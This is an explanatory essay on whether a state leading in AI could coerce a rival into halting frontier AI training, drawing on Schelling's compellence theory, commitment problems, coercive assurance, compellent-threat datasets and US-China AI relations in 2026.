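# Demanding that a rival state halt frontier AI development

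## What it means to demand that a rival stop

A state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) could use its lead to press a rival to stop developing the most advanced systems. That would be coercion, the use of threats to change another state's conduct. Scholars of international relations have studied coercion since the early Cold War, often through cases involving nuclear weapons, and their terms apply to AI with little change.

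Suppose state A is six months ahead of state B in developing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. On 1 March, A's government tells B's government to end all frontier AI training by 1 June. If B is still training on that date, A will shut B's banks out of A's financial system. A is the coercer and B is the target.

Because B is already training, A is attempting compellence, a threat meant to make another state act, which includes stopping or undoing what it is already doing. If B had not yet begun, the same threat would have been deterrence, which is meant to keep another state from doing something it has not yet done. Thomas Schelling, the economist who coined the word "compellence", held that it is usually the harder of the two. A's demand is also an ultimatum, which is a compellent demand with a deadline and a stated penalty.

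Instead of bargaining, A could refuse to sell B any more chips or wreck B's data centers with a cyberattack. This is denial, which means withholding or destroying what a program needs, whether or not the target agrees to anything. American export controls on AI chips work mainly this way. Denial can turn into bargaining if a government that has cut off chips later offers to sell them again in return for a concession.

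Coercive assurance, the least obvious of the basic terms, is the stated or implied promise that a target will not be punished or pressed further if it complies. If B expects A to cut off B's banks anyway, or to demand in July that B dismantle its data centers too, B gains nothing by stopping in June, however frightening the penalty is.

A's demand therefore has five parts, and it can fail at any of them:

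1. The act required. "Stop training frontier AI" is too loose to enforce, because the frontier moves: a system that counts as frontier this year may be ordinary the next. A would probably have to name a number, such as no training run above 10^26 FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and totals of these measure the size of a training run.) A would also have to tell B whether it may go on using and improving the models it already has.
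2. The deadline. With too little time B cannot comply even if it wants to, and with too much it can finish the run that A is worried about.
3. The threat. The penalty has to cost B more than stopping would. B also has to believe that A would carry it out, even though a financial cutoff would hurt A's own banks and exporters.
4. The means of checking. A has to be able to tell whether B has stopped. B needs this as well, since a halt that A cannot see earns B nothing.
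5. The promise after compliance. This is the coercive assurance, and it has to cover both the penalty A has threatened and the demands A might make next.

The first and fourth parts depend on compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI systems. Chips come from a small number of factories and fill large buildings, so a coercer has a better chance of counting them than of finding out what B's researchers have learned.

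### Why A would want this, and why B might refuse

A's most obvious worry is military. AI might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep that position. If so, coming second is very dangerous, and a state that is six months ahead cannot be sure it will still be ahead when it matters.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine a military version of this idea, in which the advantage comes from artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They say this advantage depends on two conditions. Military power has to jump extremely fast, because if progress were gradual, other states would build their own systems and keep rough parity. The system also has to undermine nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear-armed state could no longer credibly threaten to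 strike back. Katzke and Futerman take both conditions from people who want the United States to race, and do not argue that either will hold. If both did hold, other states that could see the advantage coming would have a reason to interfere before it arrived, by force or by coercion. A's ultimatum is this kind of interference, but by the state in the lead.

A government can worry about a rival's frontier AI without believing in superintelligence. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives a nearer-term example in its policy paper *2028* (2026). The company's Mythos Preview model can find software flaws and chain them into an attack without human help. *2028* argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, because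 it competes with the Chinese laboratories and wants Washington to restrict them further. But the example is fairly concrete, and a defense ministry in either country could make the same argument.

The other worry is that B will lose control of what it builds as it hurries to catch up. Katzke and Futerman argue from premises the racers themselves accept. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. It would confer a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very quickly, which is when control is hardest in theory. A race also pushes each side to finish before its safety measures are ready. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations. This figure measures disclosure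 and is at most weak evidence of how well those laboratories control their systems.

This second worry is hard to use as a basis for an ultimatum because it applies equally to A. If racing makes AI hard to control, B can reasonably ask why it alone should stop when A is racing too.

B has other reasons to refuse. Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike from outside. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather that both held back, and races only because it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, so they are hopeful about agreements that both sides can verify. But in both games a state does worst if it holds back while the other races, and A's demand would put B in that position. So an argument for mutual restraint gives B no reason to accept a one-sided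 halt.

B may also doubt A's motives. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic again called for the United States to coordinate with China on slowing AI development. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), an article carried by ChinaTechNews, reported that in China these calls looked like an American attempt to keep the lead. The calls carried no threat, so a demand with a penalty attached would presumably meet more suspicion.

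B may not accept that it is behind, either. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported that in July 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said some Chinese models already led the world in certain fields. A target that thinks it is about to catch up has little reason to stop.

Finally, besides complying or refusing, B might attack A's own program if it sees that program as a threat to its survival. Katzke and Futerman describe how a rival could launch a limited cyber or conventional strike on data centers and chip factories after convincing itself that the war would stay small. A's ultimatum could make this more likely, because B would learn from it that A considers the stakes enormous and intends to continue its own program.

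### How large the American lead is

On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by comparing open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, with proprietary ones on an index built by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The gap is the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, now led with 368.

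The gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The other 29 days passed after that release. By this measure, a model falls another day behind every day until its maker releases a better one, so the American lead rises and falls with release dates.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to a defense ministry than a general index does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026, found that the top open-weight model scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

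Estimates from earlier in 2026 of how far Chinese models trail the frontier vary widely. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), placed the same model and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, where the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability from January 2026 onward. Evaluators using different tests can evidently disagree by a factor of two about how far behind a Chinese model is, and three to eight months is a fair summary of the gap for the year.

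All of these figures describe released models, and leading laboratories hold stronger ones that they have not released. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the scores on the index earlier with private models. Anthropic also says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary. If so, a comparison based on downloadable models leaves out China's strongest work. The gap between the two countries' best systems could be larger or smaller than three months, and public data don't show which. In a confrontation, each government would rely on its own intelligence about the other, and they could easily disagree about who was ahead and by how much.

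The United States has a much larger lead over China in compute than in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Public evidence suggests that American models are less than a year ahead. Anthropic attributes this narrow lead to Chinese talent, gaps in the chip controls and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

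A short lead makes the deadline hard to set. If B is three months behind and A gives it three months to comply, B can reach A's present level by the deadline if it continues at its usual pace. A shorter deadline avoids this but leaves almost no time to agree on inspections.

### No known ultimatum over AI

A news search found no American demand that China halt AI development, and none appears in reports of the two governments' talks in 2026. This doesn't prove that no state has made such a demand, because governments also make demands in private, and a public one from another state could have drawn little coverage.

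Two episodes from the summer of 2026 come closest to such a demand. In July some American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies over distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce, in a statement covered by China Daily, called this "AI hegemony" and warned of countermeasures. The American threat concerned copying, so a Chinese laboratory could stop distilling American models and go on training its own.

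In August 2026, the ChinaTechNews report *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* described a letter that the State Department planned to send to 35 countries, asking them to choose between the American and Chinese camps in AI. Despite the headline, the letter did not demand a halt to AI development. It concerned whose technology and supply chains these third countries would join.

The US and Chinese governments, by contrast, moved toward talks, though both dismissed the idea of a slowdown on 14 September. President Trump wrote that a "STRONG AND SMART" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering". Six days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Chip controls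 were not up for negotiation.

By 26 September the two sides had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe the purpose in nearly the same words as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The announced terms require neither country to stop anything. Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

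There is no AI case to study, so the evidence has to come from the nuclear record and from published proposals for using an AI lead or slowing AI down by agreement. Since 1945 governments have repeatedly pressed other states to give up nuclear programs, sometimes with deadlines, inspections and promises, and historians know a fair amount about how those states responded. The AI proposals are recommendations to governments, and most have never been tested. Applying the nuclear record to AI is an inference, and it seems weakest for the fourth part of the demand, because inspectors can weigh uranium, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy before they arrive.

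## Why stopping a rival is harder than deterring it

Thomas Schelling explained why compellence is harder than deterrence in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. His argument is mostly about timing and initiative. A state can have a severe penalty available and still be in a poor position to use it.

### Schelling's argument

A state that wants to deter sets up its threat and waits. Schelling's example is a car parked across a road. An oncoming driver decides whether there will be a collision, and the owner of the parked car only has to stay put. A driver who wants the parked car to move has a harder task, because no one will believe he means to hit it until he is going too fast to stop. A's ultimatum to B has the same weakness. If neither government acts on 1 June, B is still training frontier AI and A has backed down.

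A coercer trying to stop a rival often has to start the punishment and keep it up until the target gives in, so it must be able to withstand the harm to itself. Slow pressure suits this better than a single huge blow. In June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans, and their commanders said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew. The French depended completely on those supplies, and they withdrew. Cutting off a rival's access to chips or banking applies the same kind of pressure, though few targets depend on a coercer as heavily as de Gaulle's army did.

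Compellence, unlike deterrence, needs a deadline, because without one the target can always put off complying. The deadline has to fit both the demand and the pressure. A deadline is hard to fit to a halt in AI training, because B can switch off a training run in a day but A wants it to stay off for years. Schelling says that when compliance takes the form of lasting good behavior, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat it can repeat. So even if B stops on time, A has to keep its penalty ready to deter B from starting again, and B will notice that the threat remains.

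It can also be unclear how much a rival must do to comply. "Stop where you are" is a clear instruction, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. Schelling allows that an order to stop an activity can be just as clear if the activity is discrete, as with spy-plane flights, where complying means making no more flights. Support for insurgents is harder to define because it takes many forms and outsiders can hardly see it. AI development includes both kinds of activity. A training run above a fixed amount of compute is fairly discrete, at least on paper, but research that makes smaller runs more effective is not.

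A coercer may not know exactly what it wants its rival to do. Schelling suspected that this was true of the United States when it began bombing North Vietnam in 1965. Washington wanted a weaker insurgency in the South, but may not have known which kinds of northern help kept the insurgency going or whether Hanoi could call it off. A demand that B "give up its AI ambitions" would be similarly hard to satisfy, because B could comply in good faith and A could still decide that B had not complied.

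Compliance is also humiliating, because everyone can see it. A state that gives in to a deterrent threat can say that it never meant to act. The Soviet Union had no such excuse in 1962, when it took its missiles out of Cuba after President Kennedy had sent the navy to surround the island. Pressure can therefore make it harder to give way even as it makes it harder to refuse. In the 1950s, Chiang Kai-shek's forces held Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used to say that the United States had no vital interest in the island but could not leave it under duress. Schelling's remedy is to make demands privately, or to leave them slightly vague, so that the target can pass off compliance as its own idea. That would be hard to do with an AI halt, because A needs proof that B has stopped, and B could not easily claim the halt as its own idea with inspectors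 in its data centers.

The last difficulty is coercive assurance. A state that demands a concession must also promise not to demand another once the target complies, and it can offer little evidence for that promise except its past record. Assurance is easier in deterrence because the target can see the promise being kept every day that the deterring state doesn't attack.

### How much the coercer asks for

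Alexander George, a political scientist who studied what he called coercive diplomacy, sorted demands by how much they require of the target. The mildest is a demand that the target stop short of its goal. A demand that it undo something it has already done, for example by giving back captured land, is harder to meet. A demand that it change its government or the nature of its regime is the hardest, since the people who would have to agree would lose power.

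If A demands that B delete its best models or dismantle its data centers, as well as stop frontier training, B would have to undo years of work. Even a demand only to stop can look like the first step toward larger demands. B's leaders may treat it as an attack on the regime if they think their hold on power depends on keeping up in AI. *Coercion, Survival, and War*, a study of why coercion of weaker states fails, argues that policymakers often mismatch demands and threats, and that some demands are so severe that conceding would endanger the target's survival. A penalty short of destruction is unlikely to outweigh that danger.

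George also saw coercive diplomacy as a defensive response to an opponent's encroachment or aggression (Tracy, 2025, *Coercive Deterrence*). B is training models on its own territory, so A would have trouble presenting its demand as a response to aggression. Other governments might well conclude that A was the one upsetting the status quo.

### Why B may not believe the promise

Economists and political scientists have since explained more precisely why such promises fail. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why two rational states would ever fight, since war is costly and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose state A has an 80% chance of winning a war against state B over something worth 100, and the war would cost each side 10. A can expect 70 from fighting and B can expect 10, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 70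 and 90.

They may still fail to reach a bargain because of a commitment problem, in which one side will later have the power and the motive to break the deal. Suppose the bargain itself raises A's chance of winning a later war to 95%. B's expected result from that war is now −5, so A could come back and demand everything, and B would do better to hand it over than to fight. B can foresee this, so it does better to fight now for its 10 unless something holds A to the original deal.

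*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that preventive wars, preemptive attacks and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power share a mechanism, in which a large and rapid shift in power gives one side a reason to go back on any deal. A demand to halt AI closely fits the third case, because B values frontier AI partly as a source of future strength. If A keeps training while B complies, B's bargaining position worsens every month. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses Fearon's reasoning to argue that commitment problems create a significant risk of preemptive war before any state builds artificial superintelligence. This argument is theoretical and depends on the shift in power being as large and sudden as the essay assumes.

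A coercer's promise to make no further demands matters more when the coercer is stronger. States usually aim compellent threats at much weaker opponents, yet the threats often fail. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) explains this through reputation. A target that gives way once may look easy to push around, so it considers the demands that could follow when deciding whether to concede. The coercer could make up for this with a side payment or a smaller demand, but Sechser argues that militarily stronger coercers are more likely to underestimate what the target stands to lose, and so to offer too little. Sechser's case is Finland, which rejected Soviet demands in 1939 and went to war against a far stronger neighbor.

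Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), offer a simpler explanation. A target with no hope of building a reputation for toughness may still refuse, because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does and sees no reason to give anything up in the meantime. On Sechser's account, A can buy B's compliance if it pays enough, but on this account, payment does little good until B believes that the demands will end.

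The reputational argument doesn't hold for every target. Treisman (2004) points out that a state with limited resources and many potential enemies may deter the others better if it appeases one of them, because fighting uses up resources it would need later. Observers who understand this won't see the concession as weakness. Treisman's argument probably does little to help a coercer in an AI race between two leading states, where the target's main worry is the coercer itself.

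*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) argues that targets fear being punished even if they comply. This fear is more immediate than the one in a commitment problem, where the harm comes later, after power has shifted. The coercer faces what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise to spare a target that complies less believable. For example, a government that builds a large coalition for sanctions makes the penalty heavier, but it also gives more people a say in whether the sanctions ever end. In 2017 the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. A president in that position can threaten more convincingly than he can promise relief.

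A state can also attach several demands to one penalty. In the 1970s and 1980s, other governments pressed South Africa both to give up its nuclear program and to end apartheid. Internal documents show that South Africa's leaders expected no relief from sanctions if they conceded on the nuclear issue alone, and they built the bomb. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, but Pauly attributes that to the white government's wish to keep the weapons from a Black-majority successor.

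Complying can also give the coercer new grounds for punishment. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq destroyed its weapons programs and let inspectors in, but it disclosed only the past work it thought they already knew about. Iraqi leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and chose to defy the inspectors.

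Pauly recommends attaching a separate penalty to each demand, controlling allies and domestic opponents who might wreck a deal, and telling the target what the coercer already knows about its conduct. All three would be difficult if the United States demanded that China halt frontier AI development. China already faces American chip controls and disputes with Washington over trade and Taiwan, so Beijing would want to know which penalties a halt would end and whether Congress would agree. Inspections might also show Washington how much computing power China had, or how its models worked.

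American governments have rarely offered this kind of promise. Pauly found thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances in US National Security Strategy documents since 1987. But he doesn't think a promise has to be perfect, because targets will accept a greater risk of betrayal if the penalty for refusing is severe enough.

### An illustration: when a target complies

A short inequality puts these arguments together. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are not estimates of any real dispute. B complies if

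pC > S + qL

Here p is the chance that A carries out its threat if B refuses, and C is what B would lose from the penalty. S is what B would lose by stopping, q is the added chance that A exploits B after B complies, and L is what B would lose if that happened. The left side is therefore B's expected loss from refusing, and the right side is its expected loss from complying.

Let C and L both be 100. A state that has not started a program gives up little by staying out, so S is 5. A state already running one has to abandon work that may be close to succeeding and back down in public, so S is 20.

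| Case | p | q | Cost of refusing (pC) | Cost of complying (S + qL) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B has not started | 0.35 | 0.2 | 35 | 5 + 20 = 25 | B stays out |
| B has started | 0.35 | 0.2 | 35 | 20 + 20 = 40 | B continues |
| B has started, and the threat is more credible | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50 | 20 + 20 = 40 | B stops |
| B has started, and A has a larger lead | 0.7 | 0.6 | 70 | 20 + 60 = 80 | B continues |

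The same threat deters a state that has not begun but fails to stop one that has. With q at 0.2, A needs p above 0.25 to deter and above 0.40 to compel. The example probably understates the difference because it uses the same q for both, and Schelling thought promises were easier to believe in deterrence. If q were 0.05 for the state that has not started, any p above 0.10 would deter it.

In the last row, A is stronger and its threat is more credible, but B is also much more afraid of what A would do with its larger lead. Because C and L are equal here, B stops only if p exceeds q by more than 0.2. The larger lead narrows that difference from 0.3 to 0.1, so B refuses. A could still use Sechser's remedy and win B over with a side payment worth more than 10 to B, provided B trusted A to pay. If B is certain that A will impose the penalty whatever B does, p and q are both 1, and B refuses because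 refusing saves it the cost of stopping.

The best direct test of whether a larger lead works this way gave mixed results. In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues gave 1,028 Americans a scenario set in 2025, in which China demands that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The researchers varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

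Chinese superiority raised respondents' belief in the threat by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale and lowered their belief in China's restraint by about 0.2. Power therefore made the promise less credible, as the theory predicts, but its effect on the threat's credibility was about twice as large, and respondents were less willing to resist a stronger China. In the last row of the table, by contrast, p rises by 0.2 and q by 0.4. That outcome is possible, but a coercer shouldn't assume it will happen. Cebul and colleagues suggest it might happen when a threat is already nearly certain, because extra power can then add little to p but can still raise q. Their typical respondent thought China as likely as not to carry out its threat, which left plenty of room for power to make the threat more believable.

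A record of keeping agreements made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, without weakening the threat. But the respondents were members of the public answering questions about islands. A government deciding about a technology it thinks its survival depends on may weigh a rival's record quite differently.

The inequality also has many gaps, and the most serious for an AI halt is that S is a fixed number. If A keeps training after B stops, B falls further behind every month, even if A never makes another demand, so S grows for as long as the halt lasts. S also depends on when A makes the demand, since a program close to success is worth more to B than one that has just begun.

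B has only two choices in the model. Real targets make partial concessions or hide what they are doing, and some attack first. B also has to guess at p and q, and A's estimates may be quite different, so A could wrongly think its threat is sufficient. The model also treats B's government as a single decision-maker. Schelling observed that coercing a government may require a change in who holds power inside it, as happened in Japan before its surrender in 1945. If B's AI program has strong backers in the army or in industry, a threat that convinces the head of government may still fail.

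### Objections to the theory

In practice, the line between deterrence and compellence is less sharp than these examples suggest. Schelling himself noted that a threat to make someone stop what they are already doing has only some of the character of compellence, and that the distinction may disappear once fighting begins. His favorite example of success, the blockade of Cuba, worked partly because it resembled deterrence. Once American ships were in place, the Soviet Union had to decide whether to sail into them. Officials also make little use of the distinction. A 2017 post on Arms Control Wonk, a blog about nuclear weapons policy, observed that the Pentagon still uses "deterrence" for all sorts of situations and that "compellence" never caught on.

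Because AI training happens in separate runs, A could frame its demand as a deterrent threat. It could let B finish its current run and keep its existing models, and threaten a penalty only if B starts a new run above a certain size. This would be less humiliating for B and would lower S somewhat, but B would still be giving up an active program and would have the same reasons to doubt A's promise.

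Chinese pressure on Norway is another awkward case for Schelling, because it seems to have worked without a deadline. Tracy describes how China restricted imports of Norwegian salmon and froze high-level contacts after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the imprisoned activist Liu Xiaobo. Norway's government declined to meet the Dalai Lama in 2014, and in 2017 it issued a statement promising not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. Relations then recovered, and by 2022 Norway supplied nearly 48% of China's imported salmon. The pressure both punished past conduct and discouraged future conduct, so it doesn't fit neatly under either of Schelling's labels. China also needed seven years to get a diplomatic statement from a small country, and a state worried about a rival's next AI model would be very unlikely to have that long.

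*Contra Schelling*, a recent article on coercive strategy, objects more broadly that coercion suits today's world badly because states have many more partners to turn to. Schelling wrote when the United States and the Soviet Union each dominated a camp. During Trump's first term, for example, China answered American tariffs with restraint, since its exporters could still reach American customers through third countries. Alternatives like these reduce C in the inequality. Coercion may also do the coercer more harm than good, because other states see how it treats its targets and make themselves less dependent on it. The article still follows Schelling in recommending sanctions that are proportionate and depend on the target's behavior, which is what coercive assurance requires.

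How far this objection applies to AI depends on the penalty. A large economy can often find other customers and banks, at some cost. Replacing a supplier of advanced chips is much harder because so few factories make them. A threat to cut off chips therefore keeps more of its force than a threat of tariffs. The threat is weaker against a state that expects to lose the chips whatever it does.

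## How often compellent threats have worked

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which a state threatened military force to make another state change something. The threatened state complied fully in 87 of them, or about 41%. This is the nearest thing to a base rate for A's demand that B stop, although most of the cases are not much like a dispute over AI.

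The dataset includes only cases in which a state explicitly demanded a material change from another state, in peacetime, and backed the demand with a threat of force. It includes an Israeli demand in 1978 that Syria stop shelling Beirut, but not Zhou Enlai's warning in 1950 that American troops should not cross into North Korea, because they had not yet crossed. A's threat to cut off B's banks would fall outside the dataset because it involves no military force.

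Schelling thought that compellence needed a deadline, but few of these threats had an explicit one. Sechser suggests that leaders often prefer to keep their options open, and he leaves the question of whether deadlines help to later research.

The success rate depends on how strictly one defines success. Sechser requires the target to accept the main substance of the demands and treats partial compliance as failure. Czechoslovakia in 1968 counts as a success by this definition because its government reversed its political reforms, though only after Soviet troops invaded. If one also requires that the coercer use no force, the rate falls to roughly 30%.

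Major powers seldom make compellent threats against each other. The 210 threats form 242 pairs of coercer and target, because some threats had several coercers. Only 20 of those pairs were between two major powers, and the target was a minor power in 85% of the 242 pairs.

Threats that came with troop movements or other shows of force succeeded half the time, and threats without them only one time in eight. But a government that mobilizes its army probably already cares more about the outcome, which may explain part of the difference. Coercers that outspent their targets on the military succeeded less often (36% of cases) than those that didn't (60%). This fits Sechser's argument in *Goliath's Curse* that targets fear further demands from a strong coercer. Another possible explanation is that strong states get what they want from pliable targets without threatening them, so only the stubborn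 ones appear in the data.

### Whether nuclear superiority helps

Scholars disagree most about the effect of strength when it comes to nuclear weapons. Two 2013 articles in *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions. Kroenig (2013) found that the state with the larger arsenal has an advantage in nuclear crises. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons don't help a state compel others, and they developed the argument in "Standoffs," a chapter of their 2017 book.

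Sechser and Fuhrmann used the 242 pairs and the stricter definition of success, which rules out force. Nuclear-armed coercers succeeded 20% of the time and other coercers 32%. When only the coercer had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%, compared with 33% otherwise. After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes, past conflict and shows of force, they estimated the probability of success at 29% for a nuclear coercer and 41% for a nonnuclear one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also counted warheads in several ways, and coercers with bigger arsenals did no better by any of these counts.

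They argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing things, and that using them as punishment would hurt the coercer more than winning the dispute would help it. The coercer's own survival was not at stake in any of the failures they list, which makes the finding harder to apply to AI. A government convinced that its rival was close to a decisive strategic advantage would think its survival was at stake, so a drastic threat it made might be more believable than the threats in those cases.

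Kroenig took his cases from the International Crisis Behavior project, a large database of international crises, and asked which of two nuclear-armed states came out ahead. A state can come out ahead even when its threat fails. For example, many studies that use crisis data count the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, since the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat, since Saddam Hussein refused to leave and the coalition had to fight. If strong states tend to win the wars that their threats failed to prevent, crisis data will make strength look more useful for coercion than it is.

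The database also includes crises that involved no coercive threat. In 1964, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records this as a win for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. Sechser and Fuhrmann report that about 85% of the database's crisis observations contain no coercive threat, and they cite Kroenig's study as one that relies on such cases.

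Still, a list of explicit threats leaves out any coercion that happens without one. Scholars who think nuclear weapons help coercion argue that these weapons mostly do so without anyone mentioning them, because the weaker side takes the arsenal into account anyway. Crisis data might capture this effect.

Kroenig's result has not held up well under reanalysis. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins and colleagues found that it depends heavily on how the variables are coded and on the choice of statistical model. They instead emphasize an assured second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that such varying results are unsurprising because nuclear crises work in several ways, so the answer changes with the mix of cases.

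For a dispute between the United States and China, the most relevant cases are threats by one nuclear-armed state against another, and Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists contain only seven. The three that succeeded were the Soviet Union's demand in 1956 that Britain withdraw from the Suez Canal, and the United States' demands that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962 and stop building a submarine base there in 1970. The four that failed were three Soviet demands on China, two in 1969 and one in 1979, and India's demand in 2001 that Pakistan suppress terrorist groups.

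Seven cases are too few for a meaningful success rate. Both American successes stopped or reversed a military project, which is somewhat encouraging for a coercer, but the projects were in Cuba, and the Soviet Union could give them up without changing its programs at home. None of the threats on the lists demanded an end to a nuclear program. The closest were demands that Iraq readmit weapons inspectors, which it accepted in 1997 and refused in 1998.

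### Cases that never reach the record

Strong states' threats could have a lower success rate even if strength helps a great deal. Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes. In 50 of them, the other side expects a threat and gives way before one is made. The strong state threatens the remaining 50, and 10 (20%) comply. In 100 similar disputes with a weak state, only 20 opponents give way early. The weak state threatens the other 80, many of whom the strong state would not have needed to threaten, and 24 (30%) comply.

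| Coercer (invented numbers) | Give way before any threat | Threatened | Comply | Recorded success rate | Disputes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state | 50 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 60 |
| Weak state | 20 | 80 | 24 | 30% | 44 |
| Strong state that avoids 30 hopeless cases | 50 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 60 |

Counting only threats makes the weak state look better at coercion, even though the strong one wins more disputes. This is a selection effect, in which the way cases enter the data distorts the apparent result. The last row shows the opposite distortion, in which a coercer raises its recorded success rate by not threatening targets it expects to refuse. Both distortions probably happen, but nobody knows in what proportion.

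Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states were picking harder fights. If so, more of those states' demands should have concerned territory or leadership, but only 51% did, compared with 72% for other coercers. Nuclear states also had no consistent advantage when high-stakes and low-stakes disputes were examined separately, or when a single model covered both whether a state made a threat and whether the threat succeeded. These checks make it less likely that harder fights explain the lack of an advantage, but they can't rule it out. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge that a definitive test would require assigning nuclear weapons to states at random.

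Downes and Glaser's *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026) argued that both camps had neglected selection. When states can foresee a crisis and avoid it, those that enter it tend to be well matched, so comparing their arsenals won't predict the winner. When a threat surprises the target, the target has had no chance to take the coercer's weapons into account, so a large advantage should help the coercer. Japan, for example, went to war in 1941 without knowing that it would face atomic bombs. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%, with successes generally occurring where the theory predicts them.

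On this theory, an AI lead that B already knows about gives A little extra leverage, because B has decided to keep training despite it. A would gain more leverage from a capability B had not anticipated, such as a much better cyberweapon, but would have to reveal enough of it to be believed, and B might then find a defense.

### Sanctions and strikes against nuclear programs

American sanctions policy allows a closer comparison, because the United States used the same kind of penalty against states that had started nuclear weapons programs and states that had not. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have failed to halt existing programs, but the threat of them has deterred other states from starting. Nearly a dozen states began programs between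 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to a Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*.

Deterrence of this kind leaves no event to count, so Miller looked for indirect evidence. If the threat of sanctions works, states that depend on the United States should have become less likely to seek nuclear weapons once the policy was in place. Miller's dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), reports that they did. The United States also protects many of these states, which reduces their need for a bomb, but much of that protection began well before the late 1970s and so doesn't easily explain a change at that point. Stricter rules on nuclear exports are harder to rule out as an explanation, because suppliers adopted them in the same decade. Julia MacDonald, reviewing Miller's later book in a roundtable for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, found the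 evidence on sanctions convincing.

Because of selection, Miller's result confirms Schelling less clearly than it appears to. States that fear sanctions mostly don't start programs, so most of those the United States sanctions expected it and went ahead anyway. Their refusal to stop is weak evidence of how a state that had underestimated the risk would respond. Miller found that a credible threat can stop an active program when the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. South Korea and Taiwan both stopped programs they had already started.

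China has kept developing frontier AI through years of American chip controls, so its leaders have presumably already planned for a good deal of American pressure. By Miller's reasoning, threatening more of the same would probably do little, and A would need a penalty that Beijing needs to avoid and doesn't expect. Miller (2019) also recommends lifting penalties promptly once a target has made a bargain, without waiting for progress on unrelated disputes. Both recommendations would strengthen coercive assurance.

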